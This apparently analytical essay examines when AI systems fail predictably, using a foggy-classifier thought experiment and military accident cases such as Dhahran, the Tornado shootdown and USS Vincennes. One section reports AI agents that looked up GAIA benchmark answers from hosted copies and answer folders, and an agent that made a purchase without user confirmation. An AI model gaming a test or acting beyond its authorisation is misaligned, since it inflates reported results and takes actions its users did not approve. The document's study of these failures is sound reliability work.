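Difficulty is another guide to when AI systems will fail, though an imperfect one. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of models, including GPT and LLaMA, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). As most people would expect, the models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder. But even the larger models trained to follow instructions had no range of easy questions where they were always right or where human checkers reliably caught their mistakes. Earlier models often avoided hard questions, while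 later ones more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible, and checkers frequently missed these errors.

Later models that work through a problem at length make far fewer simple mistakes than those did. In the 2026 agent study, every model's accuracy still fell from GAIA's easiest level to its hardest. So users can expect more failures on harder tasks, but easy tasks aren't necessarily safe.

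### Do errors become more random in longer tasks?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether capable models will fail systematically or erratically. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

Suppose the right answer is 100 kilometres. A model that answers 110 on two runs has only bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 and then 110 is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. Someone who has noticed that the first model's answers are 10 kilometres too high can subtract 10 from the next one. That correction wouldn't work for the second model, although averaging many runs would help.

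In the experiments, the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures were. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If this holds for longer military tasks, operators will find it harder to learn how an agent tends to behave in the tasks where it does the most work by itself.

But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better. If an improvement cuts the squared error due to bias from 100 to 10 and the error due to variance from 20 to 10, the total falls from 120 to 20 while incoherence rises from 17 to 50 per cent. Most users would welcome that change because there would be much less error, even though the remaining errors would be harder to predict individually.

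Rabanser and colleagues found a more mixed pattern on GAIA. Some agents were less consistent on the hardest level, which needs six or more steps compared with one or two at the easiest, while others were more consistent. The two results can both be true because outcome consistency depends only on whether each attempt succeeded. An agent that gave five different wrong answers to the same question would be rated perfectly consistent but very incoherent.

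### Failures that nobody thought to test for

In the airline tasks, agents now break the rules much less often, but their violations are about as serious as before. An AI judge found that Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64 per cent of its τ-bench runs, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.2. On the study's severity scale, which runs from 0.25 to 1, violations averaged 0.70 for Haiku and about 0.63 for GPT-5.2, although the GPT-5.2 figure comes from only about four runs.

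The most common violation for all models was a wrong charge or refund. An airline that knows this can use an ordinary program to check every amount before any money moves, without having to predict which customers would be affected.

Other failures surprised the agent study's testers. While checking their own software in 2026, they found many cases in which an agent working on GAIA had gone to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answers. GAIA requires web browsing, so the agents were supposed to have web access, but the test was never meant to let them look up the answers. The testers also found that agents could open a folder containing the right answers, and that some file paths revealed which benchmark the agents were working on.

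This kind of failure is especially hard to notice because an agent that copies an answer gets the task right. Its accuracy rises, and its results on the tests of consistency and robustness may also be better than they should be. According to Princeton University, the team removed the answers and the revealing names, and blocked the common sites that host copies of GAIA. These changes deal with the routes the team found, but an agent could still find a copy on a site they didn't block.

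Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of several real failures, including one in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. This is easier to say in hindsight, because their test for rule-breaking compares an agent's behaviour with a list of rules. It would have caught the purchase only if someone had already written a rule that the agent must ask before it buys. Their rules for GAIA didn't include "do not look up the answers", and their tests gave no warning of this behaviour before someone went through the records.

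## Should a trustworthy system fail in predictable ways?

A system whose failures people can predict is usually safer than one whose failures surprise them, and it can be safer even if it fails more often. This is true only if somebody can act on the prediction, and the predictable system may be the less safe one if an enemy can create the conditions that make it fail.

The claim that a trustworthy system should fail predictably has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that when two systems fail equally often, the one with foreseeable failures is better. The strong version is that a system that fails more often can be better than one that fails less often, if people can foresee only the first system's failures. "Foreseeable" here means that operators know the conditions in which the system fails, and know them early enough to do something else.

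Rabanser and colleagues support the weak claim by pointing out that users can keep a model away from tasks it always fails, but can't do this with an equally accurate model whose failures change each time. They also make the strong claim, writing that a system with expected failures is "preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably". In an appendix they say "often preferable", which is easier to defend.

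They draw this principle from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but don't test it. Practice in those industries only partly supports the strong claim. Nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. But aviation authorities also require the most severe failures to be the rarest, so they want catastrophes to be both foreseeable and very unlikely.

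Armies may well have to choose between accuracy and predictability. According to Browne and Bailey, mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas AI failures can depend on context and be hard to anticipate. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a think-tank paper, warns that machine learning can make a weapon more accurate at certain tasks but less predictable overall.

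### The argument for foreseeable failures

The basic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators can prepare only for failures that they foresee.
2. Preparation reduces the harm that failures do.
3. So it is valuable for operators to foresee failures.

Scharre (2016) says in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that to control an autonomous system, operators must be able to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it goes wrong. They can allow for failures they anticipate, but they may lose control of the system if it fails unexpectedly.

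The first premise is too strong, because people can also prepare for failures in general. In one of Scharre's own cases, an American aircrew over Serbia in April 1999 was steering a guided weapon by camera towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the weapon into an empty field. They hadn't needed to foresee this particular mistake, because they could see the target and still had control. Stock exchanges use a similar precaution when they halt trading after a very fast fall in prices, whatever caused it.

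Some precautions work only against failures that people foresee, and these often take less work than general ones. An army that knows its classifier fails in fog can have an officer check just the foggy pictures. If it knew only that the classifier sometimes fails, the officer might have to check them all. Foreseeing failures is therefore valuable, but less so where general precautions take little work and are effective.

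### How a system that fails more can do less harm

Suppose an army can buy either of two vehicle classifiers, A and B, and 10 per cent of the pictures it needs to label are foggy. A mislabels all the foggy pictures and no others, so its error rate is 10 per cent. B mislabels 4 per cent, at the same rate in fog and in clear air, and nobody can find a pattern in its errors. An officer who labels pictures by eye gets 10 per cent wrong in any weather.

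If the officer takes over from A in fog, A labels 900 pictures correctly and the officer gets 10 of the other 100 wrong. The total error rate is 1 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for B alone. The officer can't help B in the same way, because nobody knows which pictures to hand over. If the officer took 100 of B's pictures at random, B would get 36 of the remaining 900 wrong and the officer would get 10 wrong, for a total error rate of 4.6 per cent.

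If no human is available and A has to label every picture, A's error rate is 10 per cent and B's is 4 per cent. Knowing that A will fail in fog doesn't help, because nobody is there to label the foggy pictures instead. This is why Rabanser and colleagues want requirements to become stricter as agents become more autonomous. They say that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A would also be unacceptable without supervision, even though its failures are predictable.

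If A had a sensor to detect fog, it could also give no label in those conditions. It would then make no errors but leave 100 pictures unlabelled. That is better than B's 40 errors if a missing label does less than 40 per cent as much harm as a wrong one. For a classifier that recommends targets, a missing label is probably much less harmful than a wrong one. For a system that has to recognise incoming missiles, a missing label could be just as bad.

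More generally, let f be the share of foggy pictures and h the officer's error rate in fog. If A hands the foggy pictures to the officer, the overall error rate is f × h, which is better than B's whenever it is below 4 per cent. With f at 10 per cent, the officer could get almost 40 per cent of the foggy pictures wrong and A would still have the lower error rate. This margin matters because fog probably makes labelling harder for people too.

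An army that could afford both classifiers could use A in clear air and B in fog, and get 4 pictures in 1,000 wrong. That is fewer errors than either classifier would make alone, or A with the officer. The army could combine them this way only because it knows where A fails.

Unforeseeable errors can be easier to correct, though, if they are truly random. Suppose that there are only two possible labels and that B has an independent 4 per cent chance of error each time it looks at a picture. The army could run it three times and take the majority label, which would be wrong about 0.47 per cent of the time (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³). That is less than half the error rate of A with the officer. But if B always gives the same picture the same label, as many trained classifiers do, running it again changes nothing, and its errors seem random only because nobody has found their cause.

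Whether anyone can take over also depends on the equipment. Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons, the HARM missile and the Harpy. Operators fire a HARM at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If a fault made both weapons mistake civilian objects for radars, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. Operators who discovered the fault could stop launching either weapon, but might be unable to recall a Harpy already in the air.

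A high failure rate might have a benefit if people watch failure-prone systems more closely, as Zerilli and colleagues argue in work that Pfaff cites. But that would be a reason to prefer frequent failures, not predictable ones.

### When the enemy makes the fog

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that finding and exploiting the weaknesses of AI will become a permanent part of military strategy. Scharre calls one form of this "behavioral hacking", which means using a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into doing something. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study.

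Suppose smoke affects A the way fog does, and the enemy makes enough smoke that 600 of every 1,000 pictures are foggy or smoky. The smoke does not affect B.

| Situation | A's error rate | B's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal fog, officer takes over from A | 1% | 4% |
| Normal fog, no human available | 10% | 4% |
| Enemy smoke, officer takes over from A | 6% | 4% |
| Enemy smoke, no human available | 60% | 4% |

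B is now better even when the officer can take over. The officer's workload has also risen from 100 pictures to 600. If the officer has time to label only 200 of them and A labels the other 400, the officer gets 20 wrong and A gets 400 wrong, for a total error rate of 42 per cent. The army could leave those 400 unlabelled, but then it would not know what was in most of the smoke, which may be what the enemy wanted.

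B's advantage lasts only as long as the enemy can't find a pattern in its errors. An enemy who captured a copy could test it on far more pictures than its owners ever did. If the enemy discovered that B failed on vehicles with a certain paint pattern, only the enemy could predict those failures. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on UK defence, notes that an opponent may use its own AI to control a deception.

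*FlyAI* (2024) argues that a less predictable AI system is safer, and proposes feeding the responses of a living fly into a computer's decisions. It points out that hackers have sometimes worked out how an AI system behaves from the seed of its random-number generator, the starting value that determines all its "random" choices. It also mentions a thief who won millions of dollars by stealing random numbers from a lottery machine. Secrecy is essential for a lottery, where every number is as good as any other. A patrol drone could likewise choose at random between equally good routes. But a classifier has right and wrong answers, so adding random errors to make it less predictable would only make it worse.

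### Can operators foresee what an enemy can't?

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which "one" can answer the question of what an AI system will do. "One" could be the operator or the enemy. The paper counts an outcome as predictable only if it can be foreseen when the system is deployed, and the operator and the enemy may have quite different information at that point.

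We can apply their definition to each side separately. If the enemy doesn't know about A's weakness, 10 per cent of pictures are foggy. If it does, it uses smoke, and fog or smoke obscures 60 per cent of pictures. An officer who knows about the weakness takes over from A in fog and smoke. Otherwise, the officer always follows A.

| A's total error rate | Enemy doesn't know | Enemy knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
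| Officer knows | 1% | 6% |
| Officer doesn't know | 10% | 60% |

The officers' knowledge of the weakness removes nine-tenths of the errors, whether or not the enemy also knows. Telling the officers would be worthwhile even if it were certain to tip off the enemy and saying nothing were certain to keep the weakness secret, because the total error rate would be 6 per cent instead of 10. That would change if the officers got more than about one in six foggy pictures wrong. If they got 20 per cent wrong, for example, telling them would raise the total error rate to 12 per cent. It could also change if they had too little time for all the extra pictures.

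So once an army has a system with a pattern of failure, it usually gains by teaching its operators the pattern. Whether to buy such a system in the first place is a harder question, and depends on how well the army can keep the enemy from exploiting the pattern. There are several ways to try:

- **Choose weaknesses that the enemy can't trigger.** If a classifier fails only when its own camera has been running for six hours, the operator can rest it, and the enemy can't do much to bring the failure on.
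- **Give the warning only to the operator.** A confidence score on the officer's screen doesn't directly tell the enemy which pictures the classifier finds difficult.
- **Vary the response.** The army could divide foggy pictures at random between officers, radar and another classifier. The enemy might know that fog is a weak spot but couldn't count on any particular mistake.
- **Limit what can follow from a failure.** If nobody may fire without a second source of evidence, the enemy gains less from causing a wrong label, even if it knows exactly how to do so.

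Secrecy alone is likely to be fragile, because every officer who uses the classifier has to know about its problem with fog. The enemy may also notice that the unit grounds its drones in bad weather.

Secrecy also hinders research. EFF, a digital rights group, has urged militaries to work on making machine learning more predictable and to share that research with academic and civilian researchers. An army could probably publish its methods for finding weak spots without revealing those of a particular weapon. But outsiders would still need to examine the weapon itself to find failures that its owners missed.

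An army may even want the enemy to be able to predict some of what its systems will do. Scharre points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, which makes unexpected interactions between them more likely. His example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. US regulators first blamed an automated sale that interacted badly with high-speed trading programs. Five years later, prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official said the trader's conduct was a significant part of the cause. Researchers attribute the crash to a mixture of factors.

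The crash may therefore have involved both kinds of danger, with programs too predictable to a manipulator and too unpredictable to each other. Two armies with autonomous drones could have the same problems, and as Scharre notes, they would have no regulator to suspend the fighting. In a tense standoff, both sides would benefit if each could tell that the other's drones wouldn't fire first.

### Identical systems fail together

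Scharre worries most that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every copy. People also make terrible mistakes in war, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. He therefore wants armies to consider the damage all the weapons of one type could do together before anyone can stop them. A fleet could be more dangerous than human crews even if each weapon failed less often than a human crew.

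Suppose 100 drones each label one vehicle every morning, and fog covers the whole area one morning in ten. With classifier A, the drones make no mistakes on the nine clear mornings and 100 on the foggy one. With classifier B, if the drones' errors are independent, about four are wrong each morning, and the chance that 20 or more are wrong on the same morning is less than one in 100 million. An army might cope with four mistakes a day much more easily than with 100 at once.

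But the commander can foresee the bad morning and keep A's drones on the ground. Several systems can also share a failure that nobody foresees. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. According to Scharre, the testers could obviously have anticipated that the aircraft would cross the line, but they hadn't found out how the crossing would affect the software. If they had, the air force could have fixed the software before the flight or sent the aircraft another way.

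Identical copies therefore make a failure worse whether or not people can foresee it, but a foreseen failure is easier to avoid. B escapes this problem only if its copies make independent errors. If all 100 drones looked at the same vehicle and B always gave the same picture the same label, the drones would all be right or all be wrong.

An army could use several different classifiers to reduce the danger, but its operators would then have to learn where each one fails. And if the classifiers had similar training data, they might still fail together.

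### When people foresee a failure and leave it in place

An army that knows about the fog and does nothing seems more to blame for the resulting deaths than one that had no way of knowing. In a real case from 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British aircraft, partly because the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

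The extra blame isn't a good reason to prefer unforeseeable failures. If it were, armies could improve their position by testing less. What someone knew can matter in law as well as in ethics, but the sensible response to a known failure is to fix it, avoid it or warn people about it. The Patriot case is a bigger problem for the argument's second premise. Foreseeing a failure reduces harm only if the organisation acts on what it knows, which doesn't always happen.

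Foreseeable failures can also harm the same people repeatedly. In a valley that is always foggy, the officer does all the labelling under A and gets 10 per cent wrong, while B would get 4 per cent wrong. The army as a whole is better off with A, which has an overall error rate of 1 per cent against B's 4 per cent, but the people who live in the valley are worse off. The commander knows this in advance, so using A there would be hard to justify if B were available. B's errors might also affect some group unfairly, but nobody would know which.

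### Failures that are missing from the list

Knowing about some failures can make people think they know about all of them. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had protection against earthquakes, loss of power and floods. In 2011, an earthquake cut off its power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high. The water went over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Scharre uses the accident to show that a plant can be ready for several dangers separately but not for one event that causes them all at once.

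Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI weapons to have hidden failure modes like those of self-driving cars. She argues that real-world testing is essential for finding them and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. Taddeo and colleagues think that nobody can account for every source of error in an AI system, and that even a system without errors may do something formally correct that nobody wanted or foresaw. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, suggests that unpredictability may be inherent in these models but cites Taddeo and colleagues for the view that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

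Unknown failures could weaken the case for A. Suppose A also fails in clear air at some rate u that nobody has noticed. With the officer taking over in fog, the total error rate is 0.9u + 1 per cent, which is lower than B's 4 per cent as long as u is below about 3.3 per cent. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier, 89 clear-air pictures without a mistake are enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The army could easily run such a test, but the result would apply only to pictures like those in the test.

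The problem is much more serious when a single failure would be a disaster. An army would then need to show that unlisted failures are extremely rare, and people are bad at judging how rare such failures are. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer.

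An incomplete list of failures is better than none, as long as people don't mistake it for a complete one. The comparison between A and B should therefore allow for failures that nobody has found yet.

### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Commanders trust soldiers even though they can't predict when each one will make a mistake. In the example, the officer fails on 10 per cent of pictures, and nobody knows which. The officer is as unpredictable as B and wrong more than twice as often, but the army is still safer if it gives A's foggy pictures to the officer. A fallback can be unpredictable as long as it does well enough in the cases where the main system fails.

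This shows that people can sensibly rely on someone whose individual mistakes they can't foresee, but not that they should rely on an unpredictable machine in the same way. One reason is that human errors vary from person to person, as Scharre says. Another is that people can often recognise when an instruction makes no sense. Soldiers ordered to attack their own side may suspect an enemy trick, but an autonomous weapon might carry out the order.

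Human mistakes are also easier for other people to imagine. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks identified images resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, even though they usually recognised objects about as well as people do. An officer can guess that a tired colleague might confuse two similar lorries, but would have little reason to expect a neural network to mistake static for an animal.

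None of this requires machines to be perfectly predictable. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) suggests modelling human-AI teams on human-animal teams, while accepting that the two differ in important ways. It says that a system that adapts and makes decisions on incomplete information will rarely be wholly predictable. This is consistent with Roff and Danks's use of a dog handler as a model. However, a handler's experience with one dog is little help in predicting how 1,000 copies of a program will behave together.

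### When each claim holds

The weak claim holds when operators can recognise the conditions for failure in time and have a better option than following the system. If nobody can act on the warning, a system that fails predictably is as bad as one that fails unpredictably. The two systems' failures must also be about equally severe, since a foreseeable attack on a hospital is worse than an unforeseeable attack on an empty truck.

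The weak claim can fail if an enemy creates enough fog or smoke. Suppose only 4 per cent of pictures are normally foggy, so A and B have the same failure rate. With the officer taking over, A's total error rate is 0.4 per cent. B would become the better choice only if the enemy raised the share of pictures with fog or smoke above 40 per cent, more than ten times the normal level. The army should therefore ask whether the enemy could do this, and whether its own officers could handle the extra pictures.

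The strong claim also requires that the errors remaining after a handover, together with any undiscovered failures, do less harm than the other system's errors. If 10 per cent of pictures are normally foggy, the enemy can cancel A's advantage by making fog or smoke more than four times as common. B would also beat A and the officer together if it failed on only 0.5 per cent of pictures, even though nobody could foresee its errors. A trustworthy system therefore doesn't have to fail predictably if it fails rarely enough, but the army then has to find evidence that its failures are that rare.

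Even when A is clearly better than B, it may not be good enough to use. Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a principle from safety engineering, that those in charge should make risks as low as reasonably practicable. They also say that the acceptable level of risk should fall as the impact of a decision rises. An error rate of 1 per cent might be fine for sorting archive photographs but far too high for choosing targets, even if everyone knew that all the errors would occur in fog.

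## What happened when military operators misjudged how a system could fail?

Operators have misjudged their equipment even when other people understood how it would fail. In 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Engineers already knew that the air defence system there lost accuracy the longer it ran, but they had given its users only a vague warning. The crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had learned to trust a system that could mistake an aircraft for a missile. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread equipment that was mostly working.

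| Accident | Technical fault | Known beforehand | What operators had heard | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dhahran, 1991 | A clock error grew with running time | Engineers knew for two weeks | "Very long run times" could affect targeting | Left the system on for over 100 hours |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria for missiles; the aircraft didn't identify itself | US forces had seen identification equipment do badly in exercises | Trust the system and fire early | Fired, with about a minute to decide |
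| USS Vincennes, 1988 | One identification signal probably came from another aircraft | The Navy never claimed that the system could identify aircraft types | Iran might attack around 4 July | Fired at a climbing airliner they thought was descending |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | New software acted when it shouldn't | Boeing had assessed this hazard | Little about the new software | Responded in ways Boeing hadn't assumed |

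### Dhahran: a failure that engineers could calculate

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles at them. Its designers expected it to be used against Soviet aircraft in Europe, with each battery moving after a few hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead kept batteries in fixed positions to stop Scud missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire at the missile.

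GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to the way the computer handled time:

1. The clock counted tenths of a second since the system started. After 100 hours, the count was 3,600,000.
2. To predict a Scud's position, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, which made its value for 0.1 too small by about 0.000000095.
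3. Over 3,600,000 tenths of a second, the error added up to about 0.34 seconds.
4. After first detecting a Scud, the radar looked for it again only in a small predicted area called the range gate. An error of 0.34 seconds moved the range gate by 687 metres.

(The 687 metres implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres.)

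The system could lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours.

On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received data from Israeli crews showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the office could have calculated that it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. It didn't, because officials thought that other users never ran their systems for as long as eight hours. The office released a software correction on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

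The office also sent users a message on 21 February, warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming. The office didn't define "very long", and GAO mentions no instruction to restart the system. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A run of more than 100 hours that ended on 25 February must have begun by about 21 February, so a crew that knew the limit would have had about four days to restart the battery.

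The conditions for this failure could be predicted almost to the hour, but nobody had all the information needed to predict it at Dhahran. The engineers knew how the error grew but not how long the battery had been running, and the crew, who did know, didn't realize it mattered. American commanders had portable recorders that could have revealed the drift, but decided not to use them because the recorders might cause a shutdown.

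GAO checked the Army's explanation against the program's instructions, so the evidence for the clock error is strong. A restarted battery would have searched for the Scud in the right place, though it could still have missed.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors. Specialists understood the cause and had a fix, so the study rejects the idea that this was a "normal accident", the kind that some theorists expect from any complex system whose parts depend closely on each other. It says the specialists gave the upgrade low priority because they didn't expect the system to run for long periods. Army officials told GAO that the upgrade was delayed because wartime transport was difficult to arrange. Both explanations could be true, but transport doesn't explain the vague message, since a precise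 one could have reached users just as quickly.

### Patriot in 2003: friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005) counts eight of these as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which responded by bombing a radar.

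A Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

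The Tornado also didn't answer the battery's identification signal. Military aircraft carry IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment that replies to such signals automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure. The battery could send the signal in an encrypted mode, but it lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The Tornado's pilot and navigator didn't know about the fault. Some power failures caused no warning in the cockpit, and the ground crew's check before the flight had found nothing wrong. Aircrews had a procedure for returning without working IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew theirs had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check with a control authority after take-off.

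The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on Iraq's own weapons or on how to spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired without its crew. The crew followed the rules and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

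Waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile. They needed to know how likely a false alarm was. Based on the Defense Science Board's numbers, it seems to have been far more likely than the system's overall performance implied. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were about 60 Patriot units, so there would have been 2.46 million chances for a mistake if every unit had seen every flight. Even a one-in-a-million chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft each time would lead to two or three such accidents.

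A crew about to fire needs to know how often such a system is wrong when it reports an enemy, rather than its errors per aircraft seen, which would make it seem almost perfect. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which shot down allied aircraft. That is 18 per cent, although with so few launches it is a very rough guide to the risk in any one case.

Much less is public about the other aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down in April, and the Board's full report is classified. The report's public summary indicates that the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Breaking Defense, this happened after the Army had introduced new safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. If so, telling people to take charge of the system wasn't enough, and they also needed help recognising its mistakes.

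Besides the known weakness in IFF, the Board criticises poor information sharing between air defence systems and says that Patriot's way of operating didn't suit the war. Its largely automatic procedures would have been necessary against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq many friendly aircraft were flying. The Board recommends giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

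Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the Tornado's loss, though other safeguards might have prevented it. This seems to give automation too much weight, because the British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's route, and says the Patriot crew decided to launch the missile.

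But a crew may have little control even when it makes the final decision. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study of the system's automation. He has written that an automated system with "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system". On this view, the Army couldn't make Patriot safer just by requiring a person to make the final decision to fire.

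### USS Vincennes: correct data and a wrong picture

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. All 290 people on the plane died. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, identification equipment and weapons control. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared data recorded by Aegis with the crew's memories.

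According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Several of the crew remembered it descending, and some put it at about 7,800 feet. A sailor who coordinated tactical information repeatedly called out falling altitudes, although his display would have shown the opposite. Two medical specialists suggested that fatigue and stress had led to "scenario fulfillment". The sailor was certain that an Iranian fighter was attacking, so his mind may have rejected data that didn't fit.

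The officer in charge of air defence passed these reports to the captain without checking the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, because he relied on his colleagues instead of the display.

The crew may have first mistaken the aircraft for a fighter because of how one of the ship's identification sets worked. An operator had to choose the distance at which the set would check for signals, and this setting didn't follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator had set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. He then read a signal that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, although investigators couldn't confirm this. The ship's Aegis system recorded only a different signal from the airliner.

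The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The airliner didn't answer the ship's warnings, and the captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude in real time. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat to his own ship.

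The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Both were judging people in their own armed forces, and there is no way to test who was right.

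According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators. Crowe had noted that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from everything else, a need that better displays would address.

### How the Army and Navy used similar automation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis to see how organisations influence the use of automation. Both have modes in which people identify targets and decide whether to fire, others in which the system identifies threats for people to engage, and others in which it fires by itself unless someone stops it.

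They argue that the Army tended to trust the Patriot system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills instead of teaching operators to use judgement. Patriot's reputation after the 1991 war also encouraged trust, despite its failure at Dhahran. Even when a person had to approve each launch, operators in some of the 2003 incidents confirmed the system's mistaken identifications.

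The Navy tended to rely on human judgement, and several sailors might help identify an aircraft even when Aegis could do so automatically. A Navy training manual also warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, the kind of warning the Patriot crew needed in 2003.

However, the manual is weaker evidence than it first appears. It dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it doesn't show what the ship's crew had learned. It also says that if time is short and there is no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice would probably have fired at the Tornado too, even if they knew the device could fail, because the advice is the same whether or not it has failed.

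Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but the official investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this themselves. Aegis gave the crew accurate information about the airliner's altitude and identification signal, but they had to interpret it.

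Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk of accidents. The comparison supports little more than that, because the two services face different threats and a handful of accidents is too few to establish which training works better. The Defense Science Board recognised that an approach that relies on people may be too slow when many missiles arrive at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that pilots knew little about

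Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues connect the crashes to software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to help stabilize the aircraft and prevent a stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing hadn't explained the change well to them. MCAS may have undermined Boeing's usual design principle of giving pilots the final authority.

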